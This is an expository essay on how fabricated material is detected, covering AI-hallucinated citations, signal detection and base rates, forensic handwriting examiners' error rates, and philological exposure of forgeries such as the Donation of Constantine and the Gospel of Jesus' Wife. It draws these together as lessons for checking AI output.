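# How experts detect fluent fabrication, and what that implies for overseeing AI

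## What fluent fabrication is and how detection is measured

A fluent fabrication is made-up content that passes for genuine because it looks competently produced. Examples include forged signatures, invented ancient texts, faked research papers and references to nonexistent articles. Document examiners, philologists, peer reviewers and librarians have methods for detecting such fabrications, and some of these methods are centuries old. People who check the work of AI systems now face a similar task with far more material.

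*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) examines a small fabrication, a reference that an AI model generated for a 2025 study. The reference credits Schleider, Abel and Weisz with a 2022 article on single-session interventions for mental health, in volume 18 of the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*, pages 351–378. No such article exists, but the details are plausible. Schleider publishes on single-session interventions for teenagers and has written papers with Abel and Weisz. The volume fits the year, and the page range fits the volume. The DOI, the identifier that publishers assign to an article, begins like the journal's real DOIs but does not lead to an article.

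A *fabrication* is made-up content presented as genuine or true, whether or not the person or system that made it up intended to deceive. A forger has that intent, but a large language model (a system trained on a great deal of text to produce more of it) can generate a false reference without it. People can also produce false references unintentionally, without AI. In *The mystery of the phantom reference*, Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017) traced a non-existent article that Kroonenberg had noticed in a journal's guidelines for authors. The article had received nearly 400 citations through sloppy writing and sloppy quality control.

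*Fluency* is the smoothness that makes something look competently and naturally produced, whether it is a pen stroke, a sentence or an argument. A *cue* is a feature of the object itself that tends to differ between genuine and fabricated cases, such as a hesitant line in a signature or a volume number that does not fit the year. An *external check* compares the object with something its maker did not supply, such as a catalogue, an archive, the raw data or a rerun of the calculation. The Schleider reference has no cue that an ordinary reader could use, but an external check quickly exposes it.

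A check has to compare the claim with the outside source, not just confirm that a source exists. Linardon (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since superseded, write six short literature reviews on mental disorders, and then looked up all 176 references. Thirty-five were fabricated, and 33 of those came with a DOI. Of the 33 DOIs, 21 opened real articles on something else, so anyone who tested only whether the link worked would have passed most of the fabricated references. The outside source also has to be independent of the fabrication. Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, asked the free version of ChatGPT about a non-existent paper. The chatbot answered that the paper existed and gave as evidence a web page that had cited the same non-existent paper.

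A *hallucinated citation* is an AI-generated reference to a work that does not exist or whose authors or identifiers are invented. Studies apply different definitions, which changes their counts. Linardon counted 35 references as invented, but treated a reference with the right title and authors and a wrong DOI as real with an error. Another 51 references had wrong DOIs, and counting them all as invented would raise the total to 86, about half of the sample.

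### False origin and false content

A detector may be checking where an object came from or whether its statements are right. An object has a *false origin* if its author or date is not what it is claimed to be, and *false content* if what it states is wrong. Either can occur without the other. A careful forger of a general's letter will give the correct date of a battle, since a wrong date could expose the forgery, while a letter the general did write may be full of lies.

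Research on forgery mostly concerns false origin, so its typical external checks test a document's origin rather than whether its text is true. A document examiner compares a disputed signature with a *known sample*, meaning material of established origin. A historian asks for a manuscript's *provenance*, the documented history of where it came from and who has held it.

*AI oversight* means people, with or without tools, judging AI output to accept, correct or reject it or to train the system. These people usually know that the output came from an AI. In a Yale School of Medicine study that Axios describes in *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, first-year medical students revised their own clinical notes with the help of drafts they knew were AI-generated. The drafts often left out important details, such as how long a symptom had lasted. Every statement in such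 a note can be correct, so a checker would find the omission only by comparing the note with the patient's own account or with notes from the same visit.

In court, too, looking up a citation can show that the case does not exist but not whether AI invented it. On December 4, 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer conceded that the cases did not exist and that she had checked too little, but denied that anyone had used generative AI to write that section. The court did not determine where the citations came from and did not need to, since lawyers must verify their authorities either way. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) points out that a commercial tracker of AI failures still listed the case under generative AI.

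Tay distinguishes references to works that do not exist from references to real works that do not support the claim attached to them. A catalogue search can find the first fault, but finding the second requires reading the cited work and understanding the claim. Whether an article exists is a yes-or-no question that someone outside the field can look up, which is why *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) calls citations a "uniquely verifiable object". Most of what an AI system writes cannot be checked this way, so success rates for catching invented references are probably closer to a best case than to a typical one.

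### Why fluency persuades

Fluency used to require long practice or study. A smooth signature comes from years of signing one's own name, and writing a page of correct legal Latin took an education. Polish was therefore a rough but real sign of competence, because people who could produce it had usually also learned the subject.

In one study of how that correlation has changed in science, *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored the complexity of writing in preprints posted since 2023, using sentence length and syllables per word. They then checked whether each paper had reached a peer-reviewed venue by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI assistance, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning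 conference showed the same reversal.

The study has weaknesses. It infers AI use from word statistics in abstracts and uses publication as a proxy for quality. Reviewers who recognised and disliked machine-written prose could also have caused part of the reversal, whatever the merit of the work. Complexity is also an imperfect measure of fluency, since long words and sentences make a text harder to read. Still, the mechanism that Kusumegi and colleagues propose is plausible: once polished technical prose takes little effort to produce, it no longer indicates that its author commands the topic. References are an extreme case. *GhostCite* (2026) argues that a language model can easily imitate their surface because references follow a rigid template.

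Fluency also affects readers independently of the author's skill. Psychologists call the ease with which a reader takes something in *processing fluency*, and they have found that people judge statements to be truer when they are easier to process. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) varied only legibility. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. Sixteen named well-known cities and sixteen named obscure ones, and half of the statements about obscure cities were false. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which stand out against white, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which stand out less. The students judged the clearer statements true more often than chance and the fainter ones true at chance level.

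The effect was small (d = 0.13, or about an eighth of a standard deviation). Repeating a statement, which also makes it easier to process, has a larger effect. A 2010 meta-analysis of 70 studies by Dechêne and colleagues put it at 0.49. The experiment with coloured city names shows that ease of processing alone can make a statement more believable, but it tested students who often had little else to go on and does not show that smooth prose overwhelms an expert's judgment.

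People also seem to learn to trust fluent statements. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach proposed that they do so because fluent statements in their experience have tended to be true. In one experiment, a learning phase changed that correlation, and participants then trusted fluent statements less than disfluent ones. In another, participants who had learned that high-contrast statements tended to be false applied the lesson to statements that felt easy because they had seen them before. So readers can in principle adjust when fluency no longer indicates truth, but they would need feedback about which fluent statements were false, and they get none when nobody discovers a fabrication.

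### Counting hits and false alarms

A checker's judgment of whether an item is fabricated has four possible outcomes. Catching a fabrication is a *hit*, and accepting one as genuine is a *miss*. Calling a genuine item fabricated is a *false alarm*, and accepting it as genuine is a *correct rejection*. The hit rate is the share of fabrications the checker catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine items the checker calls fabricated. A high hit rate alone is little evidence of skill, because anyone can reach 100% by calling every item fabricated.

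Signal detection theory, the usual mathematics for judgments of this kind, supposes that every item arouses some amount of suspicion. Fabrications arouse more on average, but the two distributions overlap. *Sensitivity* is the distance between them, that is, how well the checker can tell the two kinds of item apart. (In medicine the same word means the hit rate.) The *decision threshold* is the amount of suspicion at which the checker calls an item fabricated. If both distributions are normal with the same spread, then

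d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where d′ is the sensitivity and z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations. A stricter examiner who accuses less often will have fewer false alarms and more misses, with no change in d′. Two examiners with different error rates may therefore be equally skilled and differ only in caution.

The probability that an accusation is correct also depends on the *base rate*, the share of examined items that are fabricated. Suppose a checker with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% examines 10,000 documents, of which 200 (2%) are fabricated. The checker catches 180 of the fabrications but also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 genuine documents, or 490. Of the 670 accusations, 180 are correct, or about 27%.

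With base rate p, hit rate H and false-alarm rate F, the share of accusations that are correct is pH / (pH + (1 − p)F). The table applies this formula to the same hypothetical pile of 10,000 documents. In the middle row, the checker has the same sensitivity (d′ of about 2.9) but a higher threshold.

| Base rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Fabrications caught | Genuine documents accused | Accusations that are right |
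| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 90% | 5% | 180 of 200 | 490 | 27% |
| 2% | 73% | 1% | 145 of 200 | 98 | 60% |
| 20% | 90% | 5% | 1,800 of 2,000 | 400 | 82% |

Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives a base rate of one in 277. At that rate, only about 6% of the original checker's accusations would be correct. This calculation generously assumes that the hit rate stays fixed, although people who rarely encounter fabrications tend to miss more of them.

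Overall accuracy does not show any of this. The checker in the first row gives the correct verdict on 94.9% of the documents, but someone who approved every document without reading it would be correct on 98%.

A weak screen can still be useful. If an external check takes ten minutes per document, checking all 10,000 would take almost 1,700 hours, while checking only the 670 flagged ones would take about 112. The false alarms would take up time but harm nobody, provided that the external check happens before anyone makes an accusation. The 20 fabrications the screen missed would remain undetected.

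Real screening works similarly, but some cases remain unresolved. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a survey of the literature on computing education, started from 464 suspicious references and confirmed 30 as hallucinated after conservative checking by hand. Not all of the other 434 were shown to be genuine, so 30 is a minimum. Naddaf and Quill report that *Nature*'s news team checked the 100 papers that an automated tool had ranked most suspicious out of more than 4,000. Of these, 65 had at least one invalid reference, 22 had flagged references that proved genuine, and 13 remained unclear.

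Neither exercise yields a hit rate, because nobody checked the unflagged items with the same care. Sarah Richardson, a Harvard historian of science whose name appeared on an invented reference, told Retraction Watch in *Above and beyond* (2026) that she suspects most hallucinated citations are never discovered, but records of discovered cases cannot show whether she is right.

### What tests of examiners can measure

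Researchers can count an expert's misses only if they already know which items are fake. In a *black-box study*, they give examiners cases with known answers and score only the examiners' conclusions. This design yields hit rates and false-alarm rates, and it allows a fair comparison between experts and novices who judge the same items. It does not show which cues the examiners used, or whether they would do as well on another forger's work. The researchers also choose how many of the items are fake, so the share of accusations that are correct in the test is a poor guide to casework with a different base rate. The error rate can also change a good deal depending on whether "inconclusive" verdicts are counted as errors, counted as correct answers or left out.

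Small samples also limit what we can conclude. An examiner who judges 100 independent genuine items without a false alarm could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In the hypothetical pile above, that rate would mean nearly 300 wrong accusations.

For written arguments, researchers more often use a *planted-error study*, in which they put faults into a manuscript and score reviewers on how many they report. This measures hits much better than false alarms, because a complaint about something nobody planted may be a mistake or a real flaw that the researchers overlooked. Reviewers may also notice a fault but not think it worth reporting. And the planted faults have to be ones that a reader could find in the manuscript, so these studies leave out coherent papers about invented data, which are the most worrying case.

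Tests of AI oversight also require known answers. An overseer may show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output and not look hard enough for evidence against it, but researchers can detect this only if they know which outputs were wrong. *Scalable oversight* methods are meant to let a weaker judge reliably evaluate a more capable AI system. Researchers can test these methods on problems they have already solved by other means, but the methods are meant for problems whose answers nobody knows.

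## How document examiners recognise a forged hand

Handwriting examination is one of the few kinds of detection that researchers have tested repeatedly on cases with known answers. An examiner asks whether the person who wrote a set of known samples also wrote a disputed signature, letter or will.

### The examination

Most examiners follow ACE-V, which stands for analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification. *Forensic Handwriting Examination and Human Factors*, a 2020 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), maps how American examiners carry out these steps.

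In the analysis, the examiner studies the disputed writing by itself. A copy contains less information than an original, and a few tick marks contain too little to compare with anything. Ideally the examiner decides whether the disputed writing is usable before seeing any known samples or hearing about the case, since either could sway the judgment. The examiner then records features such as slant, spacing, proportions, pen pressure and the construction of letters, and how much each varies. NIST illustrates variation with six ways of constructing a capital E. A writer who uses one or two varies narrowly, and one who uses three or four varies widely. Examiners would not expect five or six from one person unless they were deliberately changing their handwriting.

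The known samples need the same scrutiny. Samples written on request can repeat the disputed wording exactly, but the writer may be nervous or may disguise their hand, and a single sitting rarely shows their full range of variation. Everyday papers such as leases, tax returns and greeting cards show more of it. The minimum number of known signatures that textbooks recommend ranges from six to twenty. Sets attributed to one person quite often contain several people's writing (an address book is the typical case). The examiner has to notice this, which examiners of the forged Hitler diaries failed to do. But if an examiner drops samples only because they look different, the writer's range appears narrower than it is, and a genuine document is more likely to fall outside it.

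For the comparison, the examiner puts disputed and known writing side by side and lists similarities, dissimilarities and letters that appear in only one of them. The evaluation then turns on two frequencies: how often one person's writing would agree this closely with itself, and how often two people's writing would, whether by chance or because one was copying the other. As a formula, the weight of the evidence is

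likelihood ratio = P(this much agreement | same writer) / P(this much agreement | different writers).

Examiners seldom calculate the ratio and mostly estimate its parts by judgment. The formula still shows why detecting forgery is harder than ordinary identification. A forger tries to match the genuine writing, which raises the denominator, so a close match in shape is weaker evidence of authorship than it would be if no one were imitating the writer.

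The examiner reports a conclusion on a scale from identification to elimination. Identification requires a combination of distinctive shared features, no significant unexplained difference, and no serious limitation such as a poor copy. Without that distinctive combination, the examiner can say at most that the known writer probably wrote the item. Elimination requires a significant combination of differences, because illness, drink, a bad pen or a moving vehicle can cause a few differences. A second examiner then verifies the result.

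### Why copying leaves a trace

People sign their own names with practised movements that need little thought. They make each stroke in one quick motion, and a long stroke takes little more time than a short one, which movement scientists call isochrony. A forger has to steer the pen along a shape learnt by eye, which is slower. The slow pen wavers, so the line shows tremor, and it rests on the paper at the start and end of a stroke, leaving blunt ends instead of tapered ones. The forger may also stop and lift the pen in odd places to look at the model, and may press evenly where a practised writer would vary the pressure. Examiners call the overall smoothness of the writing *line quality*, and they treat poor line quality as a sign of possible forgery.

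Experiments with digitising tablets, which record the pen's movement, confirm that forgers slow down. In *Nonadherence to the isochrony principle in forged signatures* (2012), sixty people signed their own names and forged model signatures of three styles. The researchers plotted stroke duration against stroke length and fitted a line to each set of strokes. The slope was low for genuine signatures, meaning that longer strokes took little extra time, and significantly steeper for forgeries of all three styles.

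But an examiner normally has only the ink, and the visible traces are less dependable than the timing. *Exploring the significance of pen lifts as predictors of signature simulation behaviour* (Dewhurst, Ballantyne and Found, 2015) compared 2,280 simulated signatures (copies of someone's hand) with 285 genuine ones. Sixty-seven percent of the simulations had the right number of pen lifts in the right places. Another 22% had too many and 12% too few, and neither difference was statistically significant. An unexpected pen lift is therefore weak evidence on its own.

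The evidence on pressure is also mixed. In *Dynamics of Stroke Direction in Genuine and Simulated Signatures*, Mohammed, Found and colleagues (2012) recorded 600 genuine signatures and 1,350 simulations. Writers whose own signatures were at least partly legible pressed more lightly on upstrokes than on downstrokes, whether signing or forging. Writers with mostly illegible signatures showed this difference only when forging, which is the opposite of what the rule about even pressure predicts. Tremor may be a better cue. Bird, Found and Rogers (2013) concluded that tremor and the construction of the writing could help predict simulation.

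Shaky writing can also have an innocent cause. *Kinematics of signature writing in healthy aging* reports tablet recordings from 42 healthy people aged 60 to 91, whose vertical strokes became slower and less fluent with age. An old man's shaky signature may therefore be genuine, and a smooth one may be suspicious if his other signatures from that year are shaky. Bird notes in *Evaluation of Handwriting Evidence* that disguise also slows the pen. A person who alters their own signature to deny it later can therefore leave the same traces as a forger. The examiner can see poor line quality in the disputed signature but needs known samples from about the same date to interpret it.

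A forger who writes faster can produce a smoother line but loses control of the shape, so an examiner has more differences to find. This trade-off largely disappears when there is little to copy. Examiners call a signature with many strokes and turns *complex*, and it gives a forger many chances to hesitate or go wrong, while a stranger can learn to write two loops and a dash quickly. Simple writing is also more likely to match someone else's by accident. Angel, in *Handwriting Complexity*, notes that the early textbooks already called for enough writing to guard against both coincidence and undetectable imitation.

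Complexity does not make every feature of a signature harder to copy. In *The Use of Simple Dimensional Measurements in the Analysis of Simulated Signatures* (2012), twenty people copied a simple and a complex signature, and they reproduced the complex one's dimensions more consistently. Overall height and width are easy to match by eye. Complex signatures are probably hard to copy more because of the movement involved.

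### How often examiners name the wrong writer

*Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons* (Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest black-box study of handwriting examiners to date. The FBI Laboratory funded the study and employs some of its authors. Eighty-six practising examiners took part, half of them with at least 16 years of experience. Each was assigned 100 comparisons over about ten months, including ten repeats, though not everyone finished. Each comparison used scans of one questioned sample, usually about half a page, and one to five samples from a known writer.

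In 78 of the 180 different sets, one person had written everything, and in the other 102 someone else had written the questioned sample. The team deliberately made the different-writer sets hard. They used software and lay judges to search a pool of more than 4,500 writers for people with similar handwriting, and the team's own examiners then discarded the easy pairs. Ten of the remaining pairs were twins. The examiners being tested did not know what proportion of the sets matched, and they chose from five possible answers.

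| Examiner's answer | Same writer (2,863 answers) | Different writers (3,713 answers) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written by the known writer | 54.0% | 3.1% |
| Probably written | 34.3% | 4.8% |
| No conclusion | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| Probably not written | 2.1% | 47.8% |
| Not written | 1.1% | 29.6% |

When the samples came from different writers, examiners wrongly attributed them to the same writer in 7.9% of their answers (3.1% definitely, 4.8% probably). When the samples came from the same writer, examiners wrongly attributed them to different writers in 3.2% of their answers (1.1% definitely, 2.1% probably). They were much more willing to identify a writer than to rule one out. Only two of the 102 different-writer sets received a definite "not written" from most of the examiners who saw them.

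The effect of these errors depends on the case. If the known writer is suspected of writing an anonymous threat, an examiner who wrongly concludes "written" implicates an innocent person. If the known writer is the supposed signer of a will, an examiner who makes the same error misses a forgery.

Error rates also varied widely between examiners and between sets. The rate of definite wrong links was 8.7% for twins and 2.5% for other pairs. Eight examiners made 61 of the 114 definite wrong links, and 44 made none. Performance was associated with training but not with years of experience. Examiners who had less than two years of formal training, or who had testified before finishing it, gave definite answers 60% of the time, compared with 35% for the rest. The less-trained group gave more correct definite answers but also made more errors. When they said "written", they were right 89.6% of the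 time, compared with 95.2% for the others. In terms of signal detection theory, part of the difference is therefore that the less-trained group had a lower threshold for giving a definite answer.

The examiners' sense of difficulty did little to protect them from error. When they made a definite but wrong link, they had mostly rated the comparison easy or very easy. They made 23 such errors, counting repeats, on the handwriting of one pair of twins, and nobody who made one had rated the comparison difficult.

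An independent check by a second examiner should expose most errors. When one examiner had wrongly answered "written", other examiners of the same set gave that answer 7.9% of the time and "probably written" another 11.7%. A second check would work less well on pairs like the twins, where many examiners made the same mistake. The second examiner also has to work without knowing the first one's conclusion.

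The study excluded signatures, and as far as the researchers knew, all the writers wrote naturally. Its different-writer sets came from people whose handwriting happened to be similar. Because nobody was copying, slow pen strokes could not have helped the examiners tell the writers apart. The error rates are good evidence of how well examiners judge anonymous notes and ordinary letters, but they provide little evidence of how well examiners detect forgery.

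### The dispute over inconclusive answers

The psychologist Jeff Kukucka thought the 3.1% error rate was too low. In *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, Kukucka (2022) recalculated it in three steps. He argued that dividing the 114 definite wrong links by all 3,713 answers treats "no conclusion" as if it were correct. Excluding those answers leaves 3,166 and raises the rate to 3.6%. He then added the "probably written" errors, arguing that jurors give qualified and definite opinions the same weight, which raised the rate to 8.2%. Finally, he kept only the examiners who had completed every assigned set, because in his view the others had declined some comparisons, and the rate rose to 9.1%.

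In *Reply to Kukucka*, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) answered that no single error rate exists and that their supplement already reported the alternatives. They had not counted inconclusive answers as correct when calculating their rates of correct answers. They also said examiners could not pick their comparisons, since the team had fixed the order so that even half the assignment would be representative. They corrected Kukucka's figure of 8.2% to 9.3%.

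The correction is right. The published percentages imply about 293 wrong links of either strength, and 293 divided by 3,166 is 9.3%. With the correction, Kukucka's last step no longer serves its purpose, because counting only examiners who finished lowers the rate slightly, from 9.3% to 9.1%.

The rest of the disagreement is partly about what the rate should measure. Suppose the police compare an anonymous note with the writing of someone who did not write it. The chance that the examiner links that person to the note, definitely or probably, is 7.9%. Inconclusive answers belong in the denominator of this rate because they are a possible outcome. The chance of a wrong link when the examiner gives an opinion either way is 9.3%. This rate is a better measure of the opinions themselves, and it prevents an examiner from diluting errors by often declining to answer. Two of the 70 examiners who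 completed at least 50 sets gave "no conclusion" more than half the time. However, an examiner can still improve the 9.3% rate by declining the hard cases. Neither side proposes counting every inconclusive answer on a different-writer set as an error, which would give 22.6%.

Whether to include the "probable" errors makes a bigger difference, and both sides have a point. Examiners were correct 93.1% of the time when they answered "written" and 84.6% when they answered "probably written", so the two answers did convey different strengths of evidence. But a wrong "probably" can harm a defendant. Hicklin and colleagues say that the studies Kukucka cites do not show that jurors treat the two answers alike. The Australasian Society of Forensic Document Examination, which cites the study to defend the profession, itself gives the false-positive rate as 7.9%.

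A court would probably most like to know how often examiners are right when they say "written". In the study they were right 93.1% of the time, but that figure holds only for the study's own mix, in which 44% of the answers concerned same-writer sets. If only one in ten of the people compared had written the questioned item, the same examiners would be right about 66% of the time when they said "written".

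### Tests with forged signatures

In the studies that did use forgeries, examiners have usually beaten laypeople by a wide margin. Kam, Gummadidala and colleagues (2001), in *Signature authentication by forensic document examiners*, gave both groups six known signatures and six questioned ones. Examiners accepted a forgery as genuine in 0.49% of cases, compared with 6.47% for laypeople. They rejected a genuine signature in 7.05% of cases, compared with 26.1% for laypeople. Different pay incentives made no significant difference to the laypeople's results, so effort is unlikely to explain the gap.

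The examiners in that study were cautious about accepting signatures as genuine, which led to false alarms. If half of the disputed signatures they saw were forged, at best about 93% of their accusations would be right. Among ordinary bank documents, with 2% forged, the figure would be about 22%. The 7% false-alarm rate is less damaging than it sounds because examiners mostly see signatures that someone already doubts, but the calculation is a reason not to use the same judgments as a general screen.

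*Simulation Detection in Handwritten Documents by Forensic Document Examiners* (Kam, Abichandani and Hewett, 2015) found the opposite pattern with longer handwritten texts. None of the 19 examiners called a genuine document a simulation, but they accepted some simulations. Their error rate on simulations was 9.97%, according to the *Statement on Error Rates Associated with Handwriting and Signature Examinations* (2023) from the Australasian society ASFDE. The 26 laypeople made more errors overall.

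Part of a document examiner's expertise is knowing when to decline to give an opinion. In a 2002 trial by Sita, Found and Rogers, 17 examiners and 13 laypeople judged 150 questioned signatures. ASFDE gives the examiners' error rate as 3.4%, while the laypeople were wrong in 19.3% of their opinions. The examiners also answered "inconclusive" significantly more often than the laypeople, and their years of practice had no significant relation to their error rates.

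Caution does not explain most of the gap, however. *A comparative review of error rates in forensic handwriting examination* (Crot and Marquis, 2024) averaged the results of many studies of signatures and other handwriting. Experts erred in 2.6% of all answers and were inconclusive in 22%, while laypeople erred in 20% and were inconclusive in 8%. Among conclusive answers, the error rates were roughly 3% for experts and 22% for laypeople.

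Found and Rogers (2003), in *The Initial Profiling Trial of a Program to Characterize Forensic Handwriting Examiners’ Skill*, separated two questions that other tests combine: whether someone had simulated or disguised a signature, and who wrote it. Two university staff members practised a colleague's signature 15 times a day for a week and made 12 attempts a day for the test. The colleague supplied genuine signatures, disguised ones, and what the researchers call auto-simulations, which were meant to look like another person's forgeries. Twenty examiners from Australia and New Zealand judged 260 signatures, and there was no lay group.

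In 95.6% of their opinions on the forgeries, the examiners recognised that the signature was simulated or disguised, and they never said so of a genuine one. But their opinions on who had written the forgeries were inconclusive 99.9% of the time, and they almost never even ruled out the known writer. They recognised auto-simulations, in which signers faked forgeries of their own signatures, as unnatural nearly as often (92.9%) and were just as unwilling to name a writer. This restraint was sensible, since a slow, laboured line could equally have come from the signer or from someone else.

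Found and Rogers report an error rate of 0.04% for authorship, or two wrong opinions in 5,200, but almost three-quarters of the opinions were inconclusive. Most examiners submitted agreed answers in groups of two or three, and the researchers counted each answer once for every member, so the two errors came from one pair of examiners accepting one forgery as genuine. The trial also involved one complex signature and two forgers, who had only a week to practise.

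Later trials in the same programme produced more errors. ASFDE reports an error rate of 4.9% across 29,811 responses in five signature trials. In a parallel series of five trials on handwritten text, the rates were below 1% for natural writing, 12.07% for disguised writing and 16.7% for simulated writing. The rates for disguised and simulated writing had been only 1.4% and 0.8% in the first three text trials, so examiners must have done far worse in the last two. ASFDE suggests fatigue or harder samples as the cause. If the samples were harder, the early rates were low partly because the forgeries were easy to detect.

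In *How signature complexity affects expert and lay ability to distinguish genuine, disguised*, Scurich, Angel and colleagues (2024) tested whether simple signatures are harder to judge. Forty-five examiners from nine countries and 101 novices each judged nine comparisons online. The examiners' true-positive rates were 65% for signatures of low complexity and 79% for medium and high. Their true-negative rates were 73% for low, 95% for medium and 83% for high. These rates give d′ values of about 1.0, 2.5 and 1.8, respectively.

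Examiners outperformed novices on the medium and high-complexity signatures but not on the simple ones. Expertise seems to help only when a signature has enough detail to examine. The drop from medium to high complexity is harder to interpret, because there were only nine comparisons, about three per level, and a single unusual signature could have caused it. Scurich and colleagues warn against treating their figures as error rates for casework.

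The examiners correctly identified only 11% of disguised signatures, whatever the signature's complexity, and the novices also struggled. In an earlier trial by Found and Rogers, examiners recognised disguise in just 2 of 420 opinions, though the disguise was so weak that they still attributed 88.6% of the signatures to the right writer. By contrast, *Insight Into Forensic Document Examiner Expertise for Discriminating Between Forged and Disguised Signatures* (Dyer, Found and Rogers, 2008) reports that eight qualified examiners could tell forgery from disguise under controlled conditions. The study used only one person's signature, so the skill may depend heavily on how that person chose to disguise it.

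### Machine-made handwriting

A writing machine doesn't need to slow down and look at a model. Signing machines such as the autopen have reproduced officials' signatures for decades, and newer robots write whole letters. In *Distinguishing Characteristics of Robotic Writing*, Dumitra, Guzowski and colleagues (2018) gave four examiners human writing and documents written by robots from Bond, a company that sold machine-written notes. The examiners could tell them apart. The robots' lines did not tremble, but their pen pressure was too even and their repeated letters could be laid exactly over one another. Because natural writing varies, examiners also treat an exact match between two signatures as a sign that one may have been cut from another document and pasted in.

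That cue depends on the machine repeating itself, and a generative model can produce a slightly different letter each time. Marcinowski‐Prażmowski (2025), in *Generative‐adversarial network for falsification of handwritten signatures*, trained such a model to forge signatures from a few examples. A generative adversarial network consists of two neural networks trained against each other, one to produce images and the other to distinguish them from real ones. Traditional examination still found features that could justify rejecting the forgeries, but most of these came from the images' low visual quality, and better generators could remove them. The study also tested only one purpose-built model, so it is weak evidence of what stronger image generators can do.

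OSAC, which develops forensic science standards under NIST, considers it an open question whether examiners can distinguish AI-generated from natural handwriting. *Implications of Artificial Intelligence-generated handwriting/signatures and the effect on handwriting examinations* (OSAC, 2025) gives the question high priority and says that no research has answered it. The document quotes the examiner Elaine Wooten, who expects examiners' advantage over other people to shrink. In February 2026 OSAC approved a separate request on signing machines, *Detection of Machine Writing versus Human Writing*, which gives that need medium priority and says that only limited research exists.

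OSAC is particularly concerned about documents that are not originals. On an original, an examiner can look for ink, grooves in the paper and changes in pressure, and a printed image of a signature has no pen stroke to examine. A scan or photocopy loses most of this evidence but keeps the shape, which is what an image generator learns to imitate.

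## How philologists and historians expose a forged text

A historian who doubts an old charter often has no original to examine. Most ancient texts and many medieval ones survive only in later copies, so the handwriting, ink and parchment date from the copyist's time. But the wording remains, and philologists, who study the language of old texts and how people copied them, can check it for words that do not fit the supposed date or that come from a source the supposed author could not have had.

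### Words from the wrong century

The Donation of Constantine is a forged decree attributed to the Roman emperor Constantine. In it, the emperor thanks Pope Sylvester for curing his leprosy and grants him Rome, all of Italy and the western provinces. Someone probably wrote it soon after the middle of the eighth century, about four hundred years after Constantine. At least ten popes cited it, and almost everyone accepted it from the ninth century to the fifteenth. In 1440, the Italian humanist Lorenzo Valla set out the case against it in his *Discourse on the Forgery of the Alleged Donation of Constantine*, which Christopher Coleman translated into English in 1922.

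Valla's best arguments concern *anachronisms*, words or institutions that do not belong to the supposed date. The first nobles the decree names are "satraps", but satraps were Persian governors, and Constantine had no officials with that title. The decree also lists Constantinople among the patriarchates, the highest-ranking bishoprics, but at the supposed date the city was still Byzantium and had no patriarch. It describes the emperor's diadem as gold, although Constantine's was cloth. The forger was apparently thinking of a medieval crown.

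Not all of Valla's arguments hold. Pearse (2001), writing as an interested amateur, reviewed them in *The Donation of Constantine*. He found that one relied on another forged document, and that a copyist's mistake could account for the word "satraps". But copying errors do not easily explain so many mistakes that all suit a much later author. Valla also checked the text against old coins, which a forger of decrees could not change. Mints went on striking Latin coins for Constantine after he had supposedly given the West away.

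Valla worked from an abridged text in a collection of church law. Later scholars had the full version and found more words from the wrong period, such as *synclitus* for the senate and *banda* for a banner. They compared these with dated documents and found the closest match in letters from the papal office of the 750s and 760s, particularly under Pope Paul I. This comparison rules out the fourth century and suggests when and where the forger worked.

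### A patchwork of borrowed phrases

A forger can avoid most anachronisms by copying phrases from a genuine text of the period. Whoever made the *Gospel of Jesus' Wife* did this. It is a scrap of papyrus, about 4 by 8 centimetres, written in Coptic, the last stage of the ancient Egyptian language. Karen King, a historian of early Christianity at Harvard, presented it at a conference in Rome on September 18, 2012. One of the broken lines reads "Jesus said to them, 'My wife ...'", and the next reads "she will be able to be my disciple". King dated the papyrus to the fourth century. She regarded it as evidence that some early Christians thought Jesus had been married, not as evidence that he had been.

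King had consulted specialists first. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Reaction to Karen King's Gospel Discovery* (2012), the papyrologist Roger Bagnall showed photographs to a group of colleagues in his living room, who unanimously thought the fragment was all right. When Bagnall saw the papyrus itself, he took the clumsy writing as a good sign. The pen was poor, the ink flowed unevenly and the scribe had imperfect control, and Bagnall thought a modern forger would need to be perversely skilled to imitate all that.

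Others took the same features as signs of forgery. The day after King's talk, several scholars at the conference told the magazine's reporter that the size, handwriting and grammar made them doubt the fragment. Two of the three anonymous reviewers for the *Harvard Theological Review* had already been critical, according to *The Gospel of Jesus' Wife* (2015), a journal article by the independent scholar Andrew Bernhard. One reviewer had written that the grammar and the look of the ink pointed to forgery. King then consulted Ariel Shisha-Halevy, an eminent Coptic linguist, who judged the text authentic based on its language and grammar.

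Leading experts examined the same cues and disagreed. The handwriting did not settle the matter either. Malcolm Choat, who examined it for the journal, found no exact parallel and no definite grounds for calling the papyrus a forgery, but he warned that this did not prove it genuine.

Comparing the fragment with another text was more productive. Three days after the announcement, the New Testament scholar Francis Watson pointed out that nearly all its wording also occurs in the *Gospel of Thomas*, a collection of sayings of Jesus that survives in Coptic in a single manuscript. In saying 55 of *Thomas*, Jesus describes a man who "will not be able to be my disciple". Deleting "not" and changing one letter to turn "he" into "she" produces the fifth line of the fragment. Watson argued that a forger had assembled the whole text from such pieces.

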